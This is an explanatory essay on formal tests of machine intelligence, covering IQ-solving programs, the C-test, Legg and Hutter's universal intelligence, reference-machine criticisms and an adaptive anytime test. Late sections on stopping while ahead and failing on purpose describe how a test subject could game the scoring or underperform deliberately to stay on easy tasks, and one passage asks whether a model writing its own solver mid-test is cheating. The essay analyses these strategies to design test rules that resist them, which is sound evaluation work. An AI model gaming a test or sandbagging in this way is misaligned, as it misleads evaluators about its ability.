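The program averaged 96.27 over the twelve tests, which Sanghi and Dowe call very close to the human average. The eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised this average considerably, as the program averaged about 78 on the other four. It did well on questions about mathematics and patterns and badly on those that needed general knowledge or language. Sanghi and Dowe note that people often show the reverse.

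They also wrote that a program with average intelligence should not depend on one particular test, because it would be rather abnormal to score over 120 on one test and under 50 on another. Their program's scores stayed within those limits, but the best and worst were more than 50 points apart. That is more than three standard deviations on the usual scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points. If a person had such results, most psychologists would suspect that something had gone wrong with the testing.

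Sanghi and Dowe also had to retype most of the questions by hand. The program could not read "wi..nt", for example, and needed "2-wi-nt". They expected a better parser to reduce or remove this work. Without one, a person did the part that involved understanding the question. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later counted a person with pen and paper as a hybrid, and by the same reasoning these scores belong partly to whoever retyped the questions.

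Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that the program perhaps meets only the lower level of Detterman's challenge, though they point out that it passed tests it had not seen before, which is closer to the higher level. That seems a little generous given the retyping. This matters less because they wanted to show that ordinary IQ tests are not suitable for machines, rather than to win the challenge, and the program's simplicity helped them show it.

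### What the program refuted

The result was also awkward for the C-test. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program solved some C-test items with high k and could score slightly better overall than people did. They call it "a fatal torpedo" to their plan to give the C-test to other kinds of system.

Levin's search helps explain how a 960-line program could beat people on items with a high calculated difficulty. The value of k reflects the work of finding a rule with no idea of what it might be, but Sanghi and Dowe's program started with a short list of likely rules, so it had little searching to do. In effect, the programmers had changed the reference machine. The easiest published item, a, d, g, j, moves forward three letters at a time. In a language with a built-in instruction for constant steps, a program for that series needs only the instruction, a starting letter and a step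 size. For a series this short, such a change can account for most of k.

People also bring prior knowledge to series, since they know the alphabet and most have met number patterns at school. But a person who is good at series is usually good at other kinds of reasoning too, so psychologists can learn a lot about someone from a few series. The Perl program was good at series but could not tell which of three people was tallest, so a high score on series does not show general ability in every kind of test-taker. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore gave up the claim that the C-test is universal, and they allow that it may capture only part of intelligence.

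Sanghi and Dowe blamed the way IQ tests are given as well as the questions. An IQ examiner reads out a fixed list and takes no account of earlier answers, so giving the test requires little intelligence. A judge in a Turing test can follow up. After the answer m, the judge could ask for the reason or propose a different alphabet. Following Dowe and Hajek, they suggested that judging a Turing test could serve as a harder test, and judging the judges as a harder one still. Passing the original test is like writing a good academic paper, judging it is like being a good referee, and judging the judges is like choosing good referees. But this brings back the human judge, whom Hernández-Orallo wanted to do without. He instead proposed a test that adapts automatically.

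Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that the experiment did not affect the connection between IQ exercises and the mathematics of induction, and they are right that the program's success does not change the value of k, the formal measure of difficulty, for any series. A designer can still use k to produce new items of known complexity without a sample of people. However, the program's success casts doubt on using k to predict how a particular subject will do. The measure was a fair guide for people, but a machine with the right rules built in can solve a complex item easily and be unable to solve a simpler one of an unfamiliar type.

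Hernández-Orallo later emphasised that series differ from most tasks because the shortest program that generates a series is both the task and the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. When the subject has to act, the two complexities can differ. A game with long, complicated rules can have a trivial winning strategy, and its difficulty should then depend on the strategy.

Researchers kept writing programs to solve IQ-test series after 2003. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes one that searches for short explanations within limits like those of human thought. It solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test called IST, which is better than the average person. A typical problem is 2, 2, 4, 8, 32, where each number after the second is the product of the previous two, so the next is 256. This program is more interesting than the Perl one because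 its designers meant the method to extend beyond number series, but we can't tell from its score on number series whether it does.

### Language models and IQ tests

Language models don't share the Perl program's most obvious weaknesses. They can process a question as written, and nobody has to write a separate rule for each type of question. Dismissing a language model's good IQ score as the same kind of trick would be unfair.

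The score is still hard to interpret. An IQ of 115 means that a person did better than about 84% of people, and what psychologists know about such people does not carry over to a language model. Eysenck's tests have also been on sale in paperback since the 1960s, so a model trained on a vast amount of text may have seen published questions with their answers. Its score would then partly measure memory, a problem that Sanghi and Dowe's program never had. The C-test's method avoids this problem because it can generate new series.

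Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo complains that the media repeatedly apply human measures such as IQ tests and college entrance exams to AI and mislead the public by ignoring how people and AI differ. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition under which "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" means the same as "she is more intelligent than he". Chen compares six candidates, including IQ, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. A C-test item tests only prediction, so an examiner who also wants to test whether the subject benefits needs tasks in which it acts on its predictions.

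Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) return to the mathematics behind the C-test in *SuperARC*, which proposes a test for the most advanced AI models. The test replaces human questions with problems of increasing complexity, based on the theory of randomness and optimal inference, and it relies on compression and prediction, much as the C-test did. Dropping the human questions should remove one source of bias, but the C-test also used calculated series instead of human questions, and a small program still beat people at it. Any test like this needs separate evidence that models that do well on it also do well on other things.

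A language model that can run code could write a program much like Sanghi and Dowe's in the middle of a series test and use it to answer the remaining items. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe sorted IQ questions into types and worked out the rules for each, and their program only applied those rules. The model would have to work out the types and rules itself, which is a reason not to call this cheating, though an examiner might.

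## From all possible environments to a finite test

Letter series leave out whatever a subject does with a pattern after finding it. Legg and Hutter's definition of 2007 includes this, because its tasks are environments in which the subject acts and collects reward. They call the quantity that they define universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

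- Υ(π), written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the subject π.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ on the chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment under the universal distribution.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the subject can expect from μ if the two interact forever.

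Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A subject that earned the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 1/2, while one that earned nothing in the simplest and 1 in each of the others would score 3/8.

The limit on total reward keeps V finite. To stay within this limit, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt the game in which a chimpanzee presses the button that matches the ball's cell. A correct first press earns 1/2, a correct second press 1/4, a correct third press 1/8 and so on, so a subject that always matches the ball earns 1 in total. A robot that always presses button 1 is right a third of the time and has an expected total of 1/3.

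Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank imaginary subjects without testing them. A subject that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, because chess is a single complex environment with a tiny weight and the machine gets little reward anywhere else. A simple program that remembers which action has brought reward after each observation scores higher than both, since nearly every environment has some regularity it can exploit. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

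### Why nobody can give this test

To apply Legg and Hutter's formula exactly, an examiner would have to run infinitely many environments, each of them forever, and know the uncomputable Kolmogorov complexity K of every one. Legg and Hutter offer the formula only as a definition, and compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularities. Statisticians cannot check a sequence for every regularity, so they check for many, but the definition remains the same. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start with the test instead, because they think a general and formal test also provides a definition of intelligence, while a definition does not automatically provide a way to measure it.

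Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found serious faults in the obvious way to build a finite test, which is to draw a random sample of environments, with simpler ones more likely, stop each one after a fixed number of interactions, and replace K with something computable. Legg and Hutter sketch much the same plan.

### Almost all the weight falls on trivial tasks

If an examiner draws environments according to their weights, one with a complexity of 1 bit will come up half the time. Excluding repeats doesn't help much, because the sample then becomes little more than a list of environments in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. Their slides give 99.6% for the 256 environments with a complexity of 8 bits or less.

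These counts can't be exactly right. An environment of at most 4 bits weighs at least 1/16, so 16 of them would use up the total weight of at most 1 and leave nothing for the infinitely many others. There must be fewer than 16, which makes the problem slightly worse because the score depends on even fewer tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same criticism with a cut-off of 100 bits. Almost all environments are more complex than that, but a subject's performance on the simpler ones determines its score almost completely.

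Suppose one subject solves every problem below 20 bits and none above, while another does reasonably well at every level. By the same calculation that gave the 95%, all the problems above 20 bits together have about a millionth of the weight, so the first subject scores higher. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that it is the more intelligent of the two. They add that a genius who was not very good at simple things would score badly.

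Giving every environment the same weight causes the reverse problem. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so as the sample grows, the simple ones stop affecting the average. The same paper illustrates this with four imaginary subjects. When complex environments dominate, three subjects tie at 0.2 and the fourth comes last with 0.15. When simple environments dominate, the fourth moves up to second place. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which the idea of "success in many environments" does not specify.

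Bill Hibbard, another researcher on machine intelligence, proposed leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, that subjects of low ability need the simple environments, and that complex environments take longer to give a reliable result. They also mention an idea from the statistician Chris Wallace, which is to give environments weights that shrink very slowly as complexity rises and still add up to 1. But an examiner who knows nothing about the subject has no basis for choosing a limit or a rate, so they let the test adjust the complexity as it goes.

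They also think that the choice between simple and complex environments matters less than it seems, because complex environments contain simple ones. An environment might behave like one simple game if the subject's first action is "left" and like an unrelated simple game otherwise. Its complexity is roughly the sum of the two games' complexities, but the subject plays only one of them. Intelligence could then be an average that converges as environments get larger. In their slides, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe list this hypothesis among the things still to be shown by theory or experiment.

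### Long programs for easy tasks

Choosing environments with a high K does not guarantee difficult ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give three examples:

- An environment behaves without any pattern for 1,000 interactions and then repeats those 1,000 forever. Its program is long because it has to list them all, but a subject with a good memory only needs to notice the repetition.
- An environment always returns the same observation and reward, except at interactions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where a complicated formula takes over. In the first thousand interactions this happens ten times.
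- An environment offers two actions and is simple everywhere except after one particular sequence of n actions, which leads to a complex region. If n is 10, a subject that acts at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting there.

In the last example the complexity is real, but hardly any subject will ever see it. This problem cannot arise with a letter series, since the subject sees every letter shown. Legg and Hutter describe a more extreme case, a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the subject does. They accept that such an environment is easy but still weight it by its complexity. They argue that the weights should reward subjects for preferring simple explanations of what they observe, and that an explanation has to cover the whole environment, including the parts that do not affect the reward.

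This reason is sound for a definition that includes every environment. It is less helpful to an examiner who has an hour and has drawn 20 environments, because the examiner will learn little about able subjects if most of those environments are easy.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the relation does hold in one direction, so an environment with a low K will look simple, but their own remarks on Go make this doubtful. They describe Go as having very simple rules but becoming more elaborate with play, and they distinguish learning a game's rules from playing it well. A program that plays perfect Go by trying every possible continuation is also short. An environment containing such an opponent therefore has a low K, but doing well in it would be extremely hard.

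### Slow environments

The program that tries every continuation in Go also has a more practical fault, which is that the subject would never live to see its first move. K ignores running time, so a very short program can keep a subject waiting for years between one observation and the next. Levin's Kt can't help as it stands, because it adds up the whole running time of a program that eventually finishes, and an environment never finishes. Averaging the time over all interactions doesn't always give a definite value either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count only the slowest response:

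Ktmax(μ, n) = the smallest value of [length of p + log(slowest response of p in the first n interactions)], over all programs p for μ

The slowest response time is the longest the program takes to return a reward and an observation after any possible sequence of actions. The test then draws environments with a probability proportional to 2^(−Ktmax) instead of 2^(−K). Needing a trillion steps for one response adds about 40 bits, which makes an environment about a trillion times less likely to be drawn. The perfect Go opponent would gain hundreds of bits, so in practice the test would never draw it.

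The limit n is needed because some environments slow down as they go on. For example, an environment that has to work out whether the number of the current interaction is prime takes longer and longer to respond, so its Ktmax would be infinite without a limit. The limit also makes Ktmax computable, but the computation is long. With three possible actions there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions, and the examiner has to find the slowest response over all of them for every candidate program. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the examiner can do the hardest part of this work in advance. In their slides, they treat the need to choose n as an unresolved problem and suggest looking for a measure without it.

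### Environments that ignore the subject

Some environments are useless for testing because the subject's actions make no difference. The program "always return the same observation and reward" is extremely short, so on many reference machines it would be among the most likely to be selected. Another environment might give a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 after that. This satisfies Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, but every subject gets the same score.

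Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude environments in which the subject can reach a point where its actions no longer affect its rewards. They describe such points as heavens and hells. To rule them out, they require environments to be reward-sensitive. An environment is reward-sensitive for n actions if, after any sequence of actions the subject might have taken, there are two ways to continue, equally long and at most n actions each, that lead to different total rewards.

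The condition still allows irreversible mistakes. A subject may go through the wrong door and never get back, as long as it can still do better or worse on the other side. Reinforcement-learning researchers often study environments where the subject can always recover from its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider this too restrictive, because mistakes in real environments are often permanent and subjects that can always recover tend to become greedier and less reflective.

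Many familiar games fail the condition. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses against good play. An examiner can fix this by changing the score, for example by ranking a loss after 45 moves above a loss after 25. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted environments in which different actions usually lead to very different situations, but they thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formalise.

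### Rewards that random behaviour cannot collect

Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on the total reward can leave little reward for what a subject learns. In the version of the chimpanzee's game with shrinking prizes, half the reward depends on the first press, when the subject can't yet know the rule. After four presses only 1/16 is left. A subject that takes ten presses to understand the game and then never makes a mistake gets almost no reward for those later presses.

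If rewards are never negative, removing the limit on the total lets even a subject that acts at random score higher the longer the test runs. A fast and stupid subject could then beat a slow and clever one by acting more often. Dividing the total by the number of interactions solves this, but only without the limit, because a total of at most 1 divided by an ever larger number tends to 0 for every subject.

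Hernández-Orallo and Dowe change the rewards in three ways. Each reward now lies between −1 and 1, with no limit on the total. The score for an environment is the average reward per interaction. The environment must also be balanced, meaning that a subject that picks its actions at random has an expected score of 0. This excludes environments that reward almost anything a subject does and those that punish almost anything. A designer can often prove that a simple environment is balanced, and can check a complex one by running a random program in it. A game in which random players nearly always lose would need a different scoring system before it could be used in the test.

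Rewards can be as low as −1, but punishing an animal would be unethical. The authors suggest that an ape could instead get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

Their worked example is another game with three buttons and three cells. This time there is a white ball in one cell and a black ball in another. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell gives a reward of 1 (two bananas), pressing the button for the black ball's cell gives −1 (no bananas), and pressing the button for the empty cell gives 0 (one banana). After each press the environment picks one of four layouts, all equally likely:

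| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, because the white ball is in cell 1 half the time and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses button 2 finds the white ball a quarter of the time and the black ball half the time, so it averages 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. The same is true of button 3. A robot that presses at random gets the mean of the three averages, (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4) ÷ 3 = 0, so the environment is balanced. Each row of the table also sums to 0, so the game would stay balanced even if some layouts were more common than others.

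The anYnt project page links to a list of errata for the 2010 paper. In the paper's version of this example, the list of possible layouts contains "empty, black, white" twice and omits "black, white, empty". This error doesn't affect the results because the game does not use the missing layout.

A subject that always follows the white ball averages 1, so the robot that never looks at the balls gets half of the perfect score. Balance only ensures that random behaviour averages 0. A fixed habit can still score well in one environment, so the sample must include enough others where it loses. Whether it does depends on how the examiner generates the sample.

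In the resulting test, the examiner uses Ktmax to draw m balanced and reward-sensitive environments, lets the subject interact n times with each, and averages the rewards. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a thousand interactions will usually be enough in an environment with a Ktmax of 5, but in a very complex one even a very intelligent subject may still do no better than chance after a thousand. They therefore multiply each result by a correction that rises with complexity and falls with the number of interactions. They never specify this correction, and they expect that any particular choice would be "a source of permanent discussion". They designed their adaptive test partly to avoid needing the correction.

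### The choice of reference machine

All of these repairs still depend on the choice of reference machine. One machine could give weights of 1/2 and 1/4 to two environments that get tiny weights on another. Because the weight is 2^-K, a 10-bit difference in K between machines changes it about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice can alter which of two subjects scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if everyone used simple reference machines.

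Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they constructed reference machines that satisfy every formal requirement and still give absurd scores.

One such machine gives every subject the same expected total reward, whatever the subject does. Suppose a subject has two possible actions and will act m times. The machine requires every program to begin with m extra bits, which it uses as switches, one for each step. If the switch for a step is on, the machine swaps the subject's two actions before the environment receives them. Every setting of the switches has the same length and so the same weight. For each environment that rewards "left" at some step, another with the same weight therefore rewards "right".

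This bears on the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all problems are equally likely. Legg and Hutter had replied that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, since it gives environments unequal weights. The reply is correct, but the machine with the switches shows that the kind of unequal weights universal intelligence uses can still give the same result. Leike and Hutter themselves call this machine unnatural. The construction works only for subjects whose whole life is shorter than the machine's shortest program.

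Leike and Hutter's other reference machine is more damaging. It can be built around any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as always pressing button 1. The machine gives about half of all the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the subject sticks to this behaviour, but gives a reward of 0 forever as soon as it does anything else. If AIXI uses this machine, it will keep pressing button 1 unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never tries another button, it never finds out whether the punishment is real. Leike and Hutter call these weights the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell (a reward of 0 forever) makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

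It follows that AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on some machines. Any computable behaviour, including that of the robot that always presses button 1, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter measure is "entirely subjective".

The condition of reward sensitivity, published five years earlier, happens to exclude this environment, because a subject in hell can no longer affect its rewards. But a slightly milder hell would meet the condition. The environment could give a reward of 1 for each press of button 1 until the subject first pressed something else, and after that offer only a balanced game with rewards of a millionth. A random subject would soon press another button and average 0 in the long run, but its actions would always affect its rewards at least slightly.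 In a footnote, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention requiring a minimum difference in reward, and a large enough minimum would exclude this environment too.

The choice of machine does far less harm in a test made of series. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant, and that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. A subject that predicts the next letter then sees the correct one, so it can recover from bad assumptions, whereas a subject that chooses a door never learns what was behind the others. Moving from series to environments let researchers test planning, but it removed this protection against a bad choice of machine.

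In 2015, Leike and Hutter saw no solution in sight to the problem of choosing a natural reference machine. An examiner could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to imitate the other, but, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, this only moves the choice to the standard machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* also lists dependence on the machine as a fault of the Legg-Hutter measure. It looks for other ways to compare agents, although it acknowledges that its own method is harder to compute.

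These results matter less in practice than the word "subjective" suggests. They prove that bad machines exist, but they don't show whether two sensible, honest designers would rank real subjects differently. Only an experiment with several machines could answer that. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe include the machine in their formulas as an explicit parameter, so a reader can see which one a test uses. They claim that the choice of machine matters less as the number of environments and interactions grows. That is plausible for ordinary machines, but it can't hold in general, since Leike and Hutter's results already concern a sum over all environments. Hernández-Orallo later designed a general class of environments for the test, which he called "(hopefully) unbiased" in the paper's title. In 2011 the anYnt team also proposed a more realistic distribution of environments, which contain other agents.

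### Should a test start from what people know?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea of a universal test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In his view, the no-free-lunch theorems mean that a system can only be intelligent relative to some range of tasks. Human intelligence seems general to us because we judge it by the tasks that people care about. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but poor at finding the longest route, although the two problems are stated in almost the same way.

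Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If a test ignores these two things, developers can raise a program's score by building in knowledge or training it on more data, without making it better at learning. A fair comparison of people and machines therefore has to hold starting knowledge constant. Chollet would limit it to what people have from birth or acquire very early: the idea that the world consists of lasting objects, the idea that some things act with goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. His test of this kind, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids.

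The Perl program that passed IQ tests supports Chollet's view of starting knowledge, since its score reflected its programmers' work more than its own ability. Leike and Hutter's results also support his argument. If nobody can avoid choosing a reference machine, there is no neutral way to weight the tasks. In terms of complexity, Chollet's recommendation amounts to choosing a reference machine on which facts about objects and counting have short programs. He recommends this because people are the subjects we most want to compare machines with.

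However, Chollet's solution excludes most of the machine kingdom. A subject that perceives the world without distinct objects, such as a swarm of simple robots or an animal that lives by smell, would fail for reasons unrelated to how well it learns. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's first requirement was that a test must favour no kind of system. An examiner can safely ignore that requirement when testing whether a program learns as well as a person, but not when comparing a swarm with a chimpanzee. Chollet's argument is convincing as advice for the first task. It doesn't prove that the second is impossible, because even a test that depends on a reference machine can show which subjects do well on a published set of environments.

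In 2026, Chen treated the choice of a definition of intelligence as a matter of usefulness, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that an exact replacement for a vague everyday word can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. He judged replacements by their similarity to the old concept, their exactness, their simplicity, and how much further science they make possible. Chen counts reward optimisation among the six leading definitions, but complains that most existing definitions are impractical for general testing.

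This complaint applies to the original formula, and the repairs of 2010 were meant to address it. Legg and Hutter's definition is only partly exact. Chen warns that words such as "broad" make a definition imprecise because everyone can read them differently. The informal version, which refers to success in "a wide range of environments", has this fault. The formula avoids it by fixing the weight of every environment, but only for people who have already agreed on a reference machine.

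Chen's own definition, based on predicting and benefiting from the predictions, has the same difficulty. The game with the white and black balls could test for intelligence in this sense, since a subject has to predict which button will give a reward and then press it. But an examiner would still have to decide which predictions to test and how much each should count.

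## A test that adapts and can be stopped at any time

In a test made of a fixed sample of environments, the examiner must choose in advance how many environments to use and how long the subject spends in each. With many environments and only a few interactions in each, most subjects will never find the patterns. With thousands of interactions in each, there is time for only a few environments, and the score depends heavily on which ones the examiner drew. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) adds that a subject usually does better with more time and worse with more complexity, so the examiner has to choose time and complexity together.

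An examiner who knows roughly what the subject is can choose suitable environments and testing time. An able subject needs a few complex environments and plenty of time, and a weak one needs many simple environments. Psychologists have separate tests for infants and adults for this reason. Without that knowledge the examiner can only guess, and guessing differently for each subject would make the scores impossible to compare. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore wanted the same procedure for every subject, one that would find the right level by itself.

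### What psychologists already had

Computerised adaptive testing does this for people. After each answer, a computer updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks the next question to match. The mathematics usually comes from item response theory. In its simplest version, which *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability θ, the item's difficulty b, and a number a for how sharply the items separate stronger people from weaker ones:

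P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The examiner learns the most from an item when its difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, which makes P exactly one half. The information from one item is a² × P × (1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a matched item gives 0.25, so 16 such items bring the standard error down to 0.5. An item that is 3 units too easy gives only about 0.045, so the examiner would need 89 of them to reach the same standard error.

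Researchers now use the same method on language models. In the medical test described in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the computer assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and draws the first question at random. It then keeps choosing the most informative unused question. The test ends after a set number of questions, such as 50 or 500, or when the standard error falls below a threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that one such method cuts the number of questions by up to 90%.

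*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that in adaptive testing, models answer different questions, which complicates direct comparison. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that these methods also typically need a bank of items whose difficulty researchers have already calibrated, which may not exist for a new test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe avoid calibration by calculating difficulty in advance with Ktmax, although the Perl program that passed IQ tests showed that a calculated difficulty can mislead.

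They also depart from the usual practice of starting in the middle of the range. An unknown subject may be a very intelligent person or a very dull program, and it may need microseconds or hours for each action. The only safe way to start is with the lowest difficulty and the shortest time.

### The algorithm

The procedure keeps track of a complexity level, ξ, and a time slot, τ. It runs as follows:

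1. Set ξ to 1 and τ to 1 microsecond.
2. Pick an environment that the subject has not yet met, with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none remains, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the subject interact with the environment until the slot runs out, and work out its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1. A subject that had no time to act gets 0.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξ × reward / 2.
5. Lengthen τ by half.
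6. Go back to step 2, unless the test is over. The score is the mean reward over all the environments so far.

All the environments are balanced, so random behaviour earns 0 on average. No environment is repeated, so a subject can't memorise one and collect easy rewards on a second visit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare the test to a random collection of video games, in which the player gets a short time with easy games and, after doing well, moves on to longer sessions with harder ones.

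A reward of 1 raises the complexity level by 50%, and a reward of −1 halves it. If a subject earns 0.5 in every round, the level rises by 25% each time, going from 1 to about 9.3 after ten rounds.

The time slot grows in every round, whatever the subject does. It passes 1 second after 35 rounds, about 3 seconds into the test, and 2 minutes after 46 rounds, about 4 minutes into the test. This exponential growth lets the examiner quickly find the time scale of almost any subject. A subject who needs a second or two for each action loses only the first 3 seconds of testing.

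### How slowness lowers the score

Those 3 seconds matter much more to a slow subject than to the examiner, because the score is an average over rounds, however long each one lasted. If a subject can do nothing in the first 35 rounds and then earns 0.5 in each of the next 10, its score is 5 ÷ 45, or about 0.11. A subject with the same skill that was fast enough to act from the first round would have scored 0.5.

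Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but the effect is very slow. A 20-minute test completes 49 rounds, and the slot exceeds 1 second in only 14 of them. A person who could do nothing in the earlier rounds and performed flawlessly in those 14 would score 0.29. To raise the average to 0.5, the same person would have to stay flawless for 49 days.

The penalty also depends on the length of the first slot, which is arbitrary. Starting at 1 millisecond instead of 1 microsecond would cut the empty rounds from 35 to 18 and raise the score from 0.11 to 0.18. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, as the smallest possible starting value, which would lower the score to 0.02. Two scores are therefore comparable only if both tests started with the same slot length and lasted equally long.

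Empty rounds also use up the easiest environments. Each round needs a new one, and fewer than 32 environments can have a complexity of 5 bits or less. By the time a person can act, after 35 rounds, the level must have passed 5, and in some classes of environment it will be far higher. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate the procedure with a row of cups, each black or white. Pressing a button changes the colour of one cup, the environment changes another, and the subject earns 1 when all the cups are white and −1 when all are black. The complexity is the number of cups, starting at three. If the examiner uses each number only once, the first game with a slot longer than a second has 38 cups.

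The examiner could easily repair this fault by counting an environment as used only if the subject had acted in it, or by starting with a longer slot. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow a longer starting slot when the examiner knows something about the subject, although the test was meant for examiners who know nothing.

### Stopping while ahead

Averaging the rewards of each round creates an opportunity to cheat, but adding them up would be worse. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo (2009) imagines students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can. One gets 10 out of 15 right, another 18 out of 42, and a third 4 out of 5. A fourth guesses at 5,000 exercises and gets 50 right. An examiner who added up the correct answers would rank the guesser first.

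A compromise between accuracy and speed doesn't help. Hernández-Orallo considers multiplying the average by the square root of the number of exercises. The first student would then get about 2.6, but somebody who gets only one exercise in a thousand right would get 3.2 by doing ten million of them. Whenever the score keeps rising with speed, a fast enough guesser gets the highest score. Limiting the time for each action doesn't work either, because the limit would have to suit both a program and a tortoise, and fast subjects would have to wait.

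If the score is the average reward, a subject that guesses at random gets about 0 in a balanced environment, but it can do better by choosing when to stop. Suppose every reward is either 1 or −1. The subject acts once at random. Half the time it earns 1 and stops with a perfect average. Otherwise it keeps guessing very fast until its average rises above 0, then stops. According to Hernández-Orallo, the expected reward from this kind of strategy can reach 0.58, although the subject has learned nothing about the environment.

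The correction makes waiting expensive. Suppose the subject has performed n actions and the last one came at time t in a slot of length τ. The examiner averages only the first n* rewards:

n* = n × t / τ, rounded down

A subject that performs 10 actions in the first 2 seconds of a 10-second slot has only its first 2 rewards counted, because 10 × 2 ÷ 10 = 2. If the slot had lasted 101 seconds, none would count, so the score for the environment would be 0. Hernández-Orallo proved that under this rule no subject can stop for good and keep a positive average in the long run. He compared eight ways of combining rewards on 12 criteria, and this one met all but the requirement to resist every other kind of clever timing.

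The proof assumes that the subject doesn't know when the slot will end. In the algorithm, each slot is one and a half times as long as the one before, so a subject with a clock could predict the end. In a 10-second slot, a subject that earned 1 with its first action could wait until the sixth second, act once more and then stop. The rule gives 2 × 6 ÷ 10 = 1.2, so only the first reward counts and the subject gets a perfect average. Varying the slot lengths at random would prevent this.

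Hernández-Orallo also proved that no way of timing actions is best in every balanced environment. He concluded that examiners have to accept timing as part of the behaviour they measure.

### Failing on purpose

A subject could also cheat by staying among the easy tasks. If the test moved down a level after any negative reward, it could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, then −0.01 in the next one, and so return to the easy level. By repeating this, the subject would average about 0.5 without ever facing a difficult task.

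Step 4 of the algorithm makes this much less attractive, because the change in level is proportional to the reward. A reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5. To return to the original level, the subject then needs a reward of −2/3, which multiplies the level by 2/3. The two rewards average 1/6. The easy environments at any one level also eventually run out, because the test doesn't repeat environments.

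### Does speed belong in intelligence?

Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though they consider it important. Psychologists offer some support for this choice. They classify intelligence tests as tests of potential, not speed, because less intelligent people seem unable to solve many hard problems however long they have.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that this is probably true, but they think treating speed and intelligence as independent goes too far. If time didn't count, a program that tried every possibility could qualify as intelligent, and building an intelligent machine would look easier than it is. They also find it intuitive that a system that can act reasonably at once and improve with more time is more adaptable than one that does nothing useful for a long while.

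Their argument is a good reason to limit time but a weaker reason to measure it in seconds. A program moved to a computer ten times faster will start scoring about six rounds earlier, so its result will rise although the program is the same. This is a fault if the subject is the program, but if the subject is a robot with its own processor, speed is as much a part of the robot as reaction time is of a person.

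Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version of the test that ignores physical time. It replaces the time slot with a number of interactions, which starts at 1 and grows by half each round, rounded up (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on). Two subjects that behave identically get the same score even if one is a thousand times slower, though testing the slower one takes a thousand times longer.

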